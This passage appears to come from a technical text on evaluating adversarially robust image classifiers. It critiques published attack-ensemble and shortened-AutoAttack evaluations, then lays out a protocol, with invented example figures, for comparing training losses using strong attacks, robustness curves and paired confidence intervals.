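Scionis and colleagues tested 30 robust networks on 1,000 images each. As the attack budget varied, 17 of the 20 networks tested under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 changed rank by at least five places, and all ten tested under ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet changed rank by at least two. In one ℓ2 comparison at a budget of 0.5, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 71.1% accuracy and a network trained against three kinds of attack had 58.9%, but the second network was more accurate at larger budgets.

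Changes in rank can exaggerate the problem. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about 3 points either way, so networks with similar accuracy may change rank by chance. Rankings at very small budgets mostly reflect clean accuracy, so they also have to change at large ones. Beyond the standard budget, Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of curves cross under ℓ∞ attacks. The crossing was clear, with one ImageNet network leading by 53.9% to 45.2% at a budget of 4 but falling behind at larger budgets. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the training loss, since the networks also differ in other ways.

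Scionis and colleagues produced the curves by combining several minimum-norm attacks within a fixed query limit, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. They started with an empty set and repeatedly added whichever search improved the average result most per query. They chose the combinations on 17 networks and checked them on the other 13.

With 12,000 queries per picture, the ℓ∞ combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of those 13 networks when whole curves were compared. The comparison used AutoAttack curves estimated by interpolating between about ten budgets. At the standard budget alone, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 networks and was 0.2 points weaker on average. AutoAttack also used fewer queries there, between 192 and 6,691 per picture. For ℓ∞ attacks, the new method's main advantage is therefore that it gives a whole curve, which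 repeated runs of AutoAttack can also provide with more computation.

All the attacks in these combinations use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks can't reliably evaluate defenses that obscure gradients. This is a serious gap when comparing training losses, so a comparison should add Square Attack or another gradient-free method.

They also suggest rejecting a new defense early if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defense's curve after 12,000, since more queries can only lower the new defense's curve further. This correctly predicts which defense would look better after 12,000 queries. Contrary to their claim, it doesn't prove which is more robust, because the established defense's curve is also an upper bound and a stronger attack could lower it too.

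### A shortened AutoAttack

Evaluation takes a lot of computation, so some researchers shorten it. Wang tested the prototype-based output layer from the previous section with a reduced version of AutoAttack that left out FAB, cut the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, and used 2,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images. Wang estimates that this raises measured accuracy by about 0.5 points compared with RobustBench. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues' network has 74.1% in Wang's tables and 73.71% on the leaderboard.

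Wang's figure of 76.4% for that network with the new layer therefore doesn't belong on the leaderboard beside figures from the full test. Wang argues that comparisons within the paper are still fair because every network faced the same settings, but this assumes that the shortcuts weakened the attack equally on all of them. A short search may miss more adversarial examples with the new layer, which has abrupt jumps, than with an ordinary one. Croce and Hein's longer run on the k-winners-take-all network shows how large this effect can be.

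Wang's protocol also takes the lowest accuracy across the attacks as the final result, which is more lenient than counting a picture as an error when any attack succeeds. The smaller test set matters most for the smallest gains. The reported improvements on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 range from 0.4 to 5.6 points. On 2,500 pictures, a gain of 0.4 points is ten pictures, which could be due to chance if the two classifiers differ on more than about 26 pictures. A gain of 2 points is about 50 pictures, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

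### Training two classifiers for a fair comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a new loss gives more robustness than cross-entropy in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8. Both networks should have the same architecture, training images, data augmentation and schedule. The attack used during training should also stay the same at first, so that only the loss in the weight update differs. A separate experiment can then change the loss that the attack maximizes.

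Each loss should get the same tuning effort, but the settings can differ. If the new loss gets 20 trials with different learning rates, weight decays and penalty weights, cross-entropy should get 20 trials too. The researcher should set aside some training images for these trials and for deciding when to stop training. The attack used on these images should have many steps and more than one attack loss, because a weak attack would favour settings that mask gradients. The researcher should make all of these choices without using the test images.

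The researcher then trains at least five models with each loss, using a different random seed for each model, and reports every run. Leaving out collapsed runs would hide the main risk of some methods, as the single-step training results showed.

### Attacking both networks

FGSM comes first, as a diagnostic only, to reveal any pictures on which PGD should succeed but doesn't.

The main attack is PGD, preferably with automatic step sizes. The researcher doubles the number of steps, and then the number of restarts, until another doubling lowers accuracy by no more than a chosen amount, such as 0.1 percentage points. The researcher repeats this with several attack losses, including cross-entropy on rescaled logits, the margin, and targeted DLR for every wrong class, and runs each attack on both networks, even if it was designed for only one.

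At least one attack should use the quantity that determines the classifier's decision, which may differ from the training loss. For a network that picks the nearest class centre, this quantity is the distance to the true centre minus the distance to the nearest wrong one. If the decision involves a step that gradients can't pass through, the researcher also needs a smooth substitute for that step.

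A gradient-free attack such as Square Attack comes last, again with more queries and restarts until its results settle. Throughout, the researcher records which pictures each attack fooled and removes a picture from the robust count as soon as any attack succeeds. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Attacks so far | Cross-entropy | New loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
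| FGSM | 58.1% | 66.0% | 7.9 |
| Adding PGD on cross-entropy | 52.4% | 57.3% | 4.9 |
| Adding the margin and targeted DLR | 50.2% | 51.4% | 1.2 |
| Adding Square Attack | 50.0% | 51.0% | 1.0 |

The new loss remains more robust, but most of its apparent advantage came from weak early attacks. If the difference is still shrinking at the last row, the researcher should run stronger attacks before concluding which loss is more robust.

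The researcher then repeats the attacks at other budgets, for example 0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. If the researcher carries adversarial pictures forward from each budget to the next, accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. Accuracy must also reach zero eventually, but this may not happen by 128. At that budget the attack can turn any picture uniform grey, but the classifier gives the grey picture only one label. Pictures whose correct label is that one need some other change, so the researcher may have to extend the curve to 255, where any picture can become any other. If the curves for the two losses cross, the researcher should report where they cross and not call either loss more robust overall.

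### A confidence interval for 10,000 pictures

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. If a model correctly classifies a share p of them under attack, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/10,000). For p = 0.5, this is 0.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±1 percentage point.

In the invented example, 5,000 pictures survive on the cross-entropy network and 5,100 on the new one. If the researcher had tested the networks on two separate sets of 10,000 pictures, the difference would be 1.0 point, give or take 1.4, and chance could explain it. But both networks faced the same pictures, so only the pictures on which they differ matter. Let b be the number that survive only on the new network and c the number that survive only on the cross-entropy network. The standard error of the difference is then

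√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If b is 600, c is 500 and n is 10,000, the difference is 1.0 point and its standard error is 0.33 points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.0 ± 0.65 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in which images were chosen. With a quarter of the images and the same proportions, the interval would widen to 1.0 ± 1.3 points and include zero.

This interval compares two particular networks, so comparing the losses also requires measuring the variation between training runs. Suppose the five cross-entropy runs end at 50.0%, 50.6%, 49.8%, 50.4% and 50.3%, and the five runs with the new loss end at 51.0%, 50.7%, 51.5%, 51.2% and 51.3%. The averages differ by 0.92 points, and a standard t-interval for two groups of five runs goes from about 0.5 to 1.4 points. Neither interval accounts for adversarial images that every attack missed. If the share of test images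 with a missed adversarial image were 1 percentage point higher for the new network than for the other, the advantage would disappear.
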